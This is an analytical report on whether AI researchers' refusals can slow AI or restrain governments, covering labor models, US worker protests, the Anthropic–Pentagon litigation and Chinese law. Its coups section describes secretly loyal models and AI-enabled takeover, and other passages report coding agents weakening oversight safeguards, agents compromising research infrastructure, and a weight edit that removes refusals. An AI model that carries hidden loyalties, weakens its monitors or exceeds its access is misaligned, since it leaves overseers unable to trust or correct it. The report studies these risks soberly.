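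Newer evidence suggests that labor still matters. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and reviewed data on its models, chips and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If more labor, whether from people or AI, can nearly double the pace of improvement, chips can't be the only constraint.

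METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

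OpenAI's November report included a survey that gives another rough estimate. The median researcher would have given up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its people, to keep using the best coding agents. Someone who holds both views thinks that losing 30 percent of the chips would be about as bad as losing 40 percent of their colleagues. If *a* is the exponent for labor and 1 − *a* the exponent for computing power, then

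0.6^*a* = 0.7^(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.41. The question was hypothetical and the two medians may come from different people, so this is weak evidence. It does fall within the range that the cost figures suggest, and close to the 0.5 in the original delay model.

### The delay model with AI labor

The original model assumed that people did all the research. To extend it, let AI supply a share *m* of a laboratory's effective research labor, and let *q* be the fraction of human labor that the laboratory loses and can't replace with other people. If AI and human labor are interchangeable, the labor that remains is

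*L* = 1 − (1 − *m*)*q*

Suppose AI supplies 80 percent of the labor (*m* = 0.8), 30 percent of the critical staff refuse to work, and managers replace half of their work. Human labor then falls by 15 percent (*q* = 0.15), but total labor falls by only 3 percent. With *a* = 0.5, the laboratory runs at about 98.5 percent of its normal speed, and a 24-month project takes about 24.4 months.

At the other extreme, people do tasks that nothing else can do, and the rest of the project has to wait for them. Losing 15 percent of human labor then slows the whole project by 15 percent, so a 24-month project takes about 28.2 months (24 ÷ 0.85), compared with 26 months in the original model, where chips partly made up for the missing people.

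In an intermediate case, AI may make each researcher more productive but do no research on its own. If so, a laboratory that loses 15 percent of its people loses 15 percent of its effective labor, however good the tools are, and the project takes 26 months, as it would without AI.

| How AI and people combine | 15% of human labor lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 80% of the work and can take over the rest | 24.4 months | 25.3 months |
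| AI multiplies what each person does | 26.0 months | 33.9 months |
| Human tasks limit everything | 28.2 months | 48.0 months |

The 80 percent figure is an assumption, but METR's results allow a rough check. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has raised the pace of research by a factor of about 1.72. With *a* = 0.5, that requires about three times as much effective labor (1.72² ≈ 2.96), so AI would be supplying about two-thirds of the total. If AI could take over the missing work, a 15 percent loss of human labor would stretch the project to 24.6 months. The OpenAI survey implies a smaller contribution from AI. A team that would give up 40 percent of its people to keep its agents gets about 40 percent of its labor from them, in which case the same loss would stretch the project to about 25.2 months.

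If the loss is spread evenly across the staff, the evidence fits the first row of the table better than the last. The last row applies only if researchers spend nearly all their time on work that agents can't do, and they don't yet. Suppose 100 researchers spend 30 percent of their time on such work. If 15 leave, the other 85 can cover it by spending about 35 percent of their time on it and handing more of their other tasks to agents.

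But the first row is too optimistic about AI. No task in Anthropic's index ran fully autonomously. In OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This looks more like the power-tool case. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore about 25 months, a delay of one month, though the delay could plausibly reach two. Both estimates depend on METR's and OpenAI's measurements, which mostly cover coding and other well-defined tasks.

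A loss concentrated among research leaders would be closer to the last row. If a few people decide which of a hundred possible improvements go into the next model, their colleagues may not be able to cover for them, and an agent that runs experiments efficiently can't identify which ones matter. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. If so, the remaining human work could become more valuable for a while, giving each person who does it more influence. A refusal could then hurt the company with fewer participants, but the company would also have fewer people to persuade, promote or pay off.

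This influence may not last long. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures only what agents cost at list prices, but the trend shows how quickly the company is moving work to them. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If a pledge takes two years to organize, machines might already be doing the work its signers meant to withhold.

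### Could AI remove a ruler's need for cooperation?

Researchers are only one of the groups whose refusal could restrain a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could weaken the restraint that all of these groups provide. Anyone who wanted to seize or keep power illegally has always needed soldiers to carry weapons, officials to run the state, and engineers to keep its systems working. Some of these people might refuse to help, or might warn others, and a leader who expects that may not try. If AI could do these jobs as well as people, a leader could replace everyone who might object.

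They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or AI company could openly make AI systems loyal to him alone, for example by putting them in charge of military equipment under his personal command. Someone who helps build the systems could make them secretly loyal to a particular person, so that they appear to serve an institution until that person gives them an order. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. All three are possible in democracies as well as dictatorships.

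Automating research makes the second and third routes easier. Today a company head who wanted to put a secret loyalty into a model would probably need help from several researchers, any of whom could refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents did the training, very few people might know about it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies let outsiders inspect their models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control how the most capable systems are used.

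The argument extends Gene Sharp's theory of power to the extreme case of a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation and so has nothing to fear from refusal. AI could also make workers easier to supervise. Fear was a poor way to manage physicists because a supervisor couldn't tell whether they were idle or the problem was hard. With AI agents, a company can record everything they do, and give the same problem to ten copies and compare the results. In August 2026 one of Anthropic's monitoring systems checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and people review only around 50 of them.

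Physical work is the most obvious obstacle to such a takeover. AI can't yet repair a tank, guard a building or replace a failed transformer at a data center, and robots are much less developed than the software. For now, a ruler who dismissed his engineers and soldiers would still depend on thousands of technicians, many of them in foreign chip factories. This dependence limits how soon the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* could apply in full, but it protects much less against a company or government that automates only its research and planning.

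A ruler also can't be sure that AI systems will obey. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in October it disclosed that two coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior. Autocrats have often avoided relying on armed men whose loyalty they couldn't judge, and they might be just as careful with AI. But unreliable AI would be a poor substitute for people who refuse out of conscience, because it might fail a democratic government just as easily.

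Companies could also build AI systems that refuse some orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed many people's help, and asks Claude to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic requests it. If this worked, every copy of the model would refuse at once, which no union or pledge has achieved among people.

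A model's refusal would work only as long as nobody changed the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) describes a simple edit that stopped 13 open-weight models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. A government that held a model's weights could try the same edit. It could also use a different model. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each declined one of the eight research problems, and the study went ahead with other models' results for that problem.

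A safeguard that makes AI decline illegitimate orders therefore still depends on people. A ruler who wants a more obedient model needs someone to make it, and a company's staff could refuse to remove the safeguard or could disclose the request. They could do this only while the company still needed people to train its models, and only if they learned of the request. An edit like the one Arditi and colleagues used takes so little work that a ruler might need just one willing engineer.

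## What have AI workers in the United States achieved, and how could the government respond?

Workers at American AI companies have persuaded their employers to drop a few projects, but nobody has shown that they slowed frontier AI or kept a tool from the military for long. The government has seldom had to respond, because another company has usually wanted the work. The government could seriously damage a company that refused, but it has little legal power to make an individual researcher work.

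### Maven, Dragonfly and the OpenAI revolt

Google employees won their best-known victory in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. That spring, about 4,000 of them signed a petition asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not seek follow-on work and published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

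Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long sought military work, took over much of it, and by 2025 its Maven contract was worth up to about $1.3 billion. Changing suppliers may have delayed the Pentagon by some months, though nobody has published an estimate. Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025.

In 2018 Google employees also opposed Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. About 1,400 signed a letter of protest and several resigned. Their protest is probably the closest American technology workers have come to refusing to build something for an authoritarian state. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. Members of Congress and human rights groups had also criticized the plan, so the employees were not solely responsible for ending it. The Chinese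 government lost very little, since Chinese companies already ran censored search engines.

Employees made the largest threat to withhold labor from an AI company in order to reinstate its chief executive, not to restrain AI development. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned within five days, and most of the board left. In the simple delay model, a company that lost that share of its staff and replaced nobody would run at about 30 percent of its normal speed.

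OpenAI's employees had advantages that people who want to slow AI would lack. None of them risked unemployment, because Microsoft had promised to hire them all. Investors also wanted Altman back. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. They threatened to continue the same research elsewhere, which is much easier than giving it up. The revolt shows that critical staff can defeat a board in less than a week if nearly all of them act together, but it doesn't show that they would do so to restrain what they build.

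### Anthropic's two limits

The most consequential American refusal so far came from a company's leadership. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible.

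Anthropic was willing to build the model but refused to allow two uses of it. Its terms already let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could enforce the two limits only through the contract, since it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. They still expected Anthropic to serve the military for up to six months while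 the military changed suppliers, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to hold to the same two limits. Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit lists it among the briefs it received in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Neither the letter nor the brief required employees to stop working.

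The refusal probably did the Pentagon little harm. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and they could keep using it in the meantime. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

But the government soon wanted something that other vendors couldn't easily supply. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The court's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos around the same time. Like a critical employee, a company in that position has leverage because it is hard to replace, and it loses that leverage when a competitor catches up.

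Anthropic's refusal may also have affected its rivals' contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays a BBC report that Google's later agreement with the Pentagon limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects of Anthropic's refusal. It also relays a report in The Information that the agreement permits use for any lawful government purpose. Both reports could be right if the limits mostly restate existing law, in which case Anthropic's refusal changed the wording of the contracts more than it changed what the military can do.

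### Google employees in 2026

In April 2026 Google employees tried to repeat their success with Maven by sending chief executive Sundar Pichai their letter against classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed it, and more than 600 people eventually did. The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Google still made the agreement within days, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies that had agreed to provide AI on classified networks.

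Staff at Google DeepMind, a London-based AI laboratory, then tried to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there supported the bid. Only existing members could vote, so the result is weak evidence of support among the roughly 1,000 people the union would represent. Google replied that its employees had not voted to unionize.

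The organizers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge on weapons. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to decline projects on moral grounds. The union said its campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Such a strike would slow the development of a general-purpose model to change how one customer uses it. It would therefore hurt Google far more than a refusal to work on the military contract, which may need few DeepMind researchers.

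Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, tried something similar alone. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using a combination of sick leave and holiday. She left in October. In her resignation letter, she objected to more than military work, telling colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil".

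Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified uses was inadequate. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had also left in June over the Pentagon contracts. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, but gave no total. If ten people left a team of 3,000 and Google replaced none of them, the simple delay model implies that a two-year project would take about one day longer. Nobody has identified a resigner whose loss would have mattered much more than that.

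Google's employees had less leverage than in 2018. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the technology industry has laid off close to 400,000 workers since the start of 2025, and companies have explicitly blamed AI for some of the cuts. Workers who once assumed they could easily find another job are now less sure. Google had also shown that it would punish disruption when it fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Finally, in 2018 Google could give up Maven without abandoning a market that all its main rivals were entering.

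A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and came from making controversial projects too damaging for the company to continue. Google lost only one contract when it gave up Maven. It would have lost much more business by refusing all classified work in 2026, so employees would have had to threaten much greater damage to make it refuse.

Meta's employees won a small concession over their working conditions. More than 1,600 signed a petition against a program that recorded their computer use to train AI models. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. If models trained on such recordings learn to do the employees' jobs, future refusals will put less pressure on the company.

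### Refusing a use and refusing to build

Most of these workers objected to particular uses of AI. Far fewer have refused to help build more capable models, whoever uses them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a clear example of such a refusal, and Liguori's letter gives both kinds of objection.

| Case | Objection | Labor withheld | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | One military contract | About a dozen resignations | Moved to other companies |
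| Project Dragonfly, 2018 | A censored product | Several resignations | Stopped |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman's dismissal | None, but over 700 threatened to leave | Continued under Altman |
| Google letter, 2026 | All classified work | None | Continued |
| DeepMind union bid, 2026 | Military uses | None at the time of the vote | Continued |
| Google resignations, 2026 | Mostly military contracts | A few people | Continued |
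| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Lack of means to slow AI | None | Continued |

Refusing a particular use of a model is easier to organize than refusing to build it, because workers can keep their jobs and most of their research. A company can also give in to its workers without falling behind its competitors. But the restraint is weak, since the general-purpose model still exists and the government can look for another one. Refusing to build would restrain every later user at once if enough people did it, but workers would have to give up the work itself.

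"Pacing the Frontier", the largest employee letter on the pace of AI, asked the US government in July 2026 for help with a slowdown. It appeared with more than 1,100 signatures and passed 1,200 the next day. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, so the letter was not a revolt against management. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

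Such a letter could still make later refusals easier to organize, because it shows each signer how many colleagues share the concern. On its own, the letter had less immediate effect than the government's actions that summer. The Trump administration had already used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted who could use the finished models, but the companies could keep working on the next ones.

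### Could the government order people to work?

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them first. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* limits this power to contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment", so the president can use it to make Anthropic accept an order but not to make its engineers stay and fill it.

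It is unclear how much the act could compel an AI company to do. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that this depends entirely on what the government demands. Handing over a finished model without usage limits takes almost no new work. Retraining a model so that it stops declining certain tasks takes skilled people, though perhaps only a few. Building a more capable model would take much of the research staff. The act is therefore most useful when the government wants something that workers have already built.

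The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, gives individuals stronger protection. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a state law that in effect made it a crime to leave a job after taking an advance on wages. Congress therefore can't simply make it a crime for an AI researcher to quit. A company can sue an employee who breaks a contract, but courts award damages rather than order the employee back to work. The amendment doesn't protect anyone's salary, shares or career.

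Military service is the main exception. The Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that a draft is not involuntary servitude, and the United States has drafted people for their skills. In 1950 Congress authorized a special draft of doctors. During the Second World War the army assigned drafted scientists and technicians to Los Alamos in the Special Engineer Detachment, and unlike Joseph Rotblat, they could not resign. Congress could try something similar with AI engineers, but it would need a new law because the president's power to draft people lapsed in 1973. Foreign researchers on temporary work visas don't have to register for the draft. A conscripted researcher could also withhold ideas as easily as Stalin's physicists could have.

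A president also can't easily take over a company to keep it running. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Even if Congress let the government seize an AI company, it would get the company's chips and models but couldn't keep the staff from resigning.

### Could it punish a company that refuses?

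Hegseth dropped the Defense Production Act and chose the supply-chain designation. Congress created the designation so that the Pentagon could exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. The government relied on two laws that define the risk slightly differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers the same risk from "any person", and also the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The 2018 wording is easier to apply to an American company that openly declines a contract term.

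The courts have disagreed. On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the government's measures as probably unlawful. It noted that outside groups had described a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. The case went to a federal appeals court on 2 April, as TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) records. On 8 April a different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). According to MeriTalk, Anthropic lost its place in Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

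In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. The government had relied largely on a fear that Anthropic could access Claude and disable it during a military operation. By then neither side disputed that Anthropic had no access to the models once the military had installed them. Lin found it hard to believe that officials really saw Anthropic as a saboteur when they had just threatened to declare it essential to national security. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

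On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the 2018 law. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential, not for its opinions about AI regulation. The majority also cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using Claude's ordinary commercial version.

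If this ruling stands, refusing a Pentagon contract term can be grounds for treating a company as a security risk. CCIA, an industry association, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this leaves contractors unsure what the government might count as a risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, saying the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Congress may also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defense bill that would forbid the government to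 designate a domestic company a security risk for declining contract terms.

The dispute makes future employee campaigns harder, even though Anthropic's employees didn't start it. In 2018 Google's managers could calculate what leaving Maven would cost, but a company that now refuses a military use has to consider losing all its Pentagon sales and spending months in court. Those risks will give even managers who privately agree with their staff a strong reason to reject employees' demands.

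### Could it put pressure on individuals?

Security clearances give the government power over people who want a career in classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely question a decision to deny one. The threat of losing a clearance means little to a researcher who objects to classified work anyway, but it is more useful against senior advisers who want to keep their roles and argue from within the government, as the government showed when it revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954.

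Clearances also make it harder for the government to replace those who refuse. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting, so the Pentagon would lose time if it had to switch to a company without one. But by May 2026, the Pentagon had eight companies ready to work on classified networks.

Visas are a more direct threat to ordinary researchers. A foreign employee on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Resigning is therefore riskier for them than for an American colleague with the same savings, even if no official threatens anyone. A Google engineer told Bansal that the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes Google staff, was asking for better protection for workers on visas. The government could also refuse to renew the visas of known organizers, but expelling scarce researchers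 would damage the program it wanted to protect and might send them to a foreign competitor.

The government's easiest response is usually to ignore the refusers and hire another company. Officials then don't have to defend their choice in court or find out who organized a petition. This worked when the government turned to Palantir after the protests over Project Maven, and to OpenAI and Google after Anthropic's refusal. It would fail only if staff at all the capable companies refused together, or if one company had a model that no other company could match.

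### What protection do refusers have?

American labor law protects most private employees who strike over pay or working conditions, including those without a union. It protects them much less when they strike over what their employer sells or to whom. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programs. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets didn't mention it. In 1981, the Court held that employers need not bargain over some basic decisions about the business's direction.

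The closest precedent for a strike against a government customer is the International Longshoremen's Association's refusal to handle Soviet cargo after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a business that has no dispute with the workers, and that an importer could sue the union for damages. In a separate case that year, it ruled that a federal court couldn't order the dockworkers to end the boycott while an arbitrator decided whether it broke their contract. A union that struck to make Google stop working for the Pentagon might likewise be able to continue its strike, but it would risk a ruinous lawsuit.

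A research strike like the one DeepMind's organizers discussed would also be legally risky in the United States. Workers who refuse only part of their work generally lose the protection that a full strike gives them, so a company could fire people who boycotted Gemini but kept doing the rest of their jobs. It can also permanently replace employees who strike over economic demands. Supervisors have no protected right to strike, and some of the senior researchers who are hardest to replace direct other people's work.

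British law, which covers the London staff, protects political strikes no better. A lawful strike there must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of duties. A strike to end a military contract would probably fail that test. A strike for an individual right to decline certain projects would have a better chance of passing, because that right would be a term of employment.

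California's labor code forbids employers to punish workers for refusing to take part in something illegal, but it doesn't protect an engineer who refuses to work on a lawful weapon because she thinks it is immoral. Most American employees have no fixed term of employment, so a company can fire them for turning down a lawful assignment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents in frontier AI if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. The law may therefore protect a safety researcher who reports that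 a model is escaping human control, but probably not one who reports a lawful but alarming military use. No state law permits anyone to publish classified information.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. There is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts can check it, but nobody elected AI researchers, who are also much richer than most of the people their choices affect. If researchers could decide which weapons the country has, they would hold public power without being accountable to the public. They could also use it in ways that people who sympathize with them today would hate, such as denying help to an ally under attack.

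Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. That arrangement would alarm anyone planning an operation. A Lawfare article that found serious legal faults in the designation still acknowledged that Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability.

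The usual reply is that declining to take part isn't a veto. An elected government may decide that the country needs an autonomous weapon, but that doesn't oblige any particular person to build it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Lin also treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon could choose a different vendor. On this view, officials could have ended the disagreement by buying from someone else, without punishing Anthropic.

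The reply that the government may go elsewhere is good when others can do the work, but then the refusal restrains very little. Once a refuser becomes irreplaceable, the refusal can override an elected government's decision. People who want workers to restrain the state are hoping that the workers will be irreplaceable, so they can't rely entirely on this reply.

Workers have a stronger case for refusing when the law is unsettled. Rozenshtein argued that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. Congress has not settled how far the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous killing, so allowing "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to the officials who want to use the AI. The elected branches also disagreed about the Anthropic dispute. Senators Warren and Kim, in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, objected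 that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to respond to emergencies. A public refusal can give legislators time and a reason to decide such questions, but secretly delaying the work can't, because nobody outside the project knows there is a question to decide.

The democratic objection also depends on voters being able to remove the government and courts being able to restrain it. It is strong against researchers who obstruct a policy that Congress has openly debated and approved. It is much weaker if officials want to use AI to evade those checks, and it has no force in a country where citizens never had them.

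## Could AI researchers in China refuse?

AI researchers in China could refuse quietly, by turning down jobs, changing fields or doing less than their best, but they are very unlikely to refuse openly and together. American employees who object to a project can sign letters, talk to reporters and resign in public. A Chinese employee who did the same would risk much more and could not turn to an independent union or court. There is no public record of anyone at a leading Chinese AI company refusing to build more capable models for reasons of conscience. This is only weak evidence that nobody has refused, because such a refusal would probably have left no record.

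### Who builds frontier AI in China

Private companies do most of China's frontier AI development. The best known are DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund), Alibaba (an e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (a startup that makes Kimi). State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also train large models, and universities and defense companies work on military uses. According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, much of the country's best AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT, mostly at technology giants and private startups. These people can change jobs much more easily than Stalin's bomb designers could. China's labor contract law lets employees resign with 30 days' written notice.

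The Chinese military can use many of the models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot without help from the companies' employees, because the companies publish the weights and anyone can download and adapt them. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. Google's employees could ask their company to give up a Pentagon contract, but a DeepSeek engineer who objects to military use may have no contract to oppose, and could restrain the military only by refusing to work on the next model.

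Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) examined the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five major papers. Only 24 percent had ties to an American institution, and most of those had spent one year in the United States. Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two papers, which brought the total to 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions and 80 had held an American affiliation.

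The 31 people who signed all seven papers are the best available list of DeepSeek's critical staff. Only ten had worked solely in China, so as many as 21 have experience abroad. Half of the 31 have more than about 1,200 citations, which suggests that many could find work at a foreign laboratory. The people DeepSeek would find hardest to replace therefore probably also have the best prospects elsewhere.

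Few DeepSeek researchers seem to want to leave China. Among DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no less likely to return. But these figures overstate how readily Chinese researchers go home, because those who settled in the United States would seldom appear on a DeepSeek paper.

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang avoided this problem in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by drawing their sample from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, instead of one company. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China employed 27.1 percent of the top researchers in 2022 and 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The 2025 sample had 10,280 people, nearly 60 percent of whom took their first degree in China,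 according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Of those graduates, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022.

These figures imply that about 1,900 of the Chinese-educated researchers in the sample worked abroad (10,280 × 0.6 × 0.31). Most of them publish academic research and have never trained a frontier model. Still, emigration has been a normal career choice in this field, so a researcher who left for reasons of conscience would not have stood out.

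### What the law allows the state to demand

Foreign governments most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. People who obstruct that work risk up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution. An intelligence agency could use the law to demand a researcher's help with an operation or a company's help in accessing a model. But the law doesn't oblige anyone to join DeepSeek or stay there. Lawyers disagree about how much such limits matter, since the Communist Party controls the courts and a company could hardly win a case against the security services. It isn't publicly known how often, if ever, the agencies have used this power on AI staff.

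The law on state secrets, which China revised in 2024, puts tighter limits on people in classified posts. They need permission to travel abroad, and for a period after leaving the post, often several years, they can't freely emigrate or choose a new employer. The rules cover researchers in military laboratories and would cover company employees assigned to classified work. Developing a commercial model isn't automatically classified, but officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret.

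China's closest equivalent to a labor draft is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. If the state declares a mobilization, it can assign most men aged 18 to 60 and most women aged 18 to 55 to support the armed forces. It is unclear whether this support would include research, and there is no sign that officials have used the law to staff an AI laboratory. Unlike the American government, the Chinese government may be able to draft AI engineers without a new law.

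New rules on leaving China took effect in September 2026, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation. Under Article 4, ministries may stop a citizen from leaving if that person has violated export controls or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on these bans, though it limits bans for other offenses to three years. Officials normally have to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal. Article 6 lets them skip this if telling the person could affect national security, so a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

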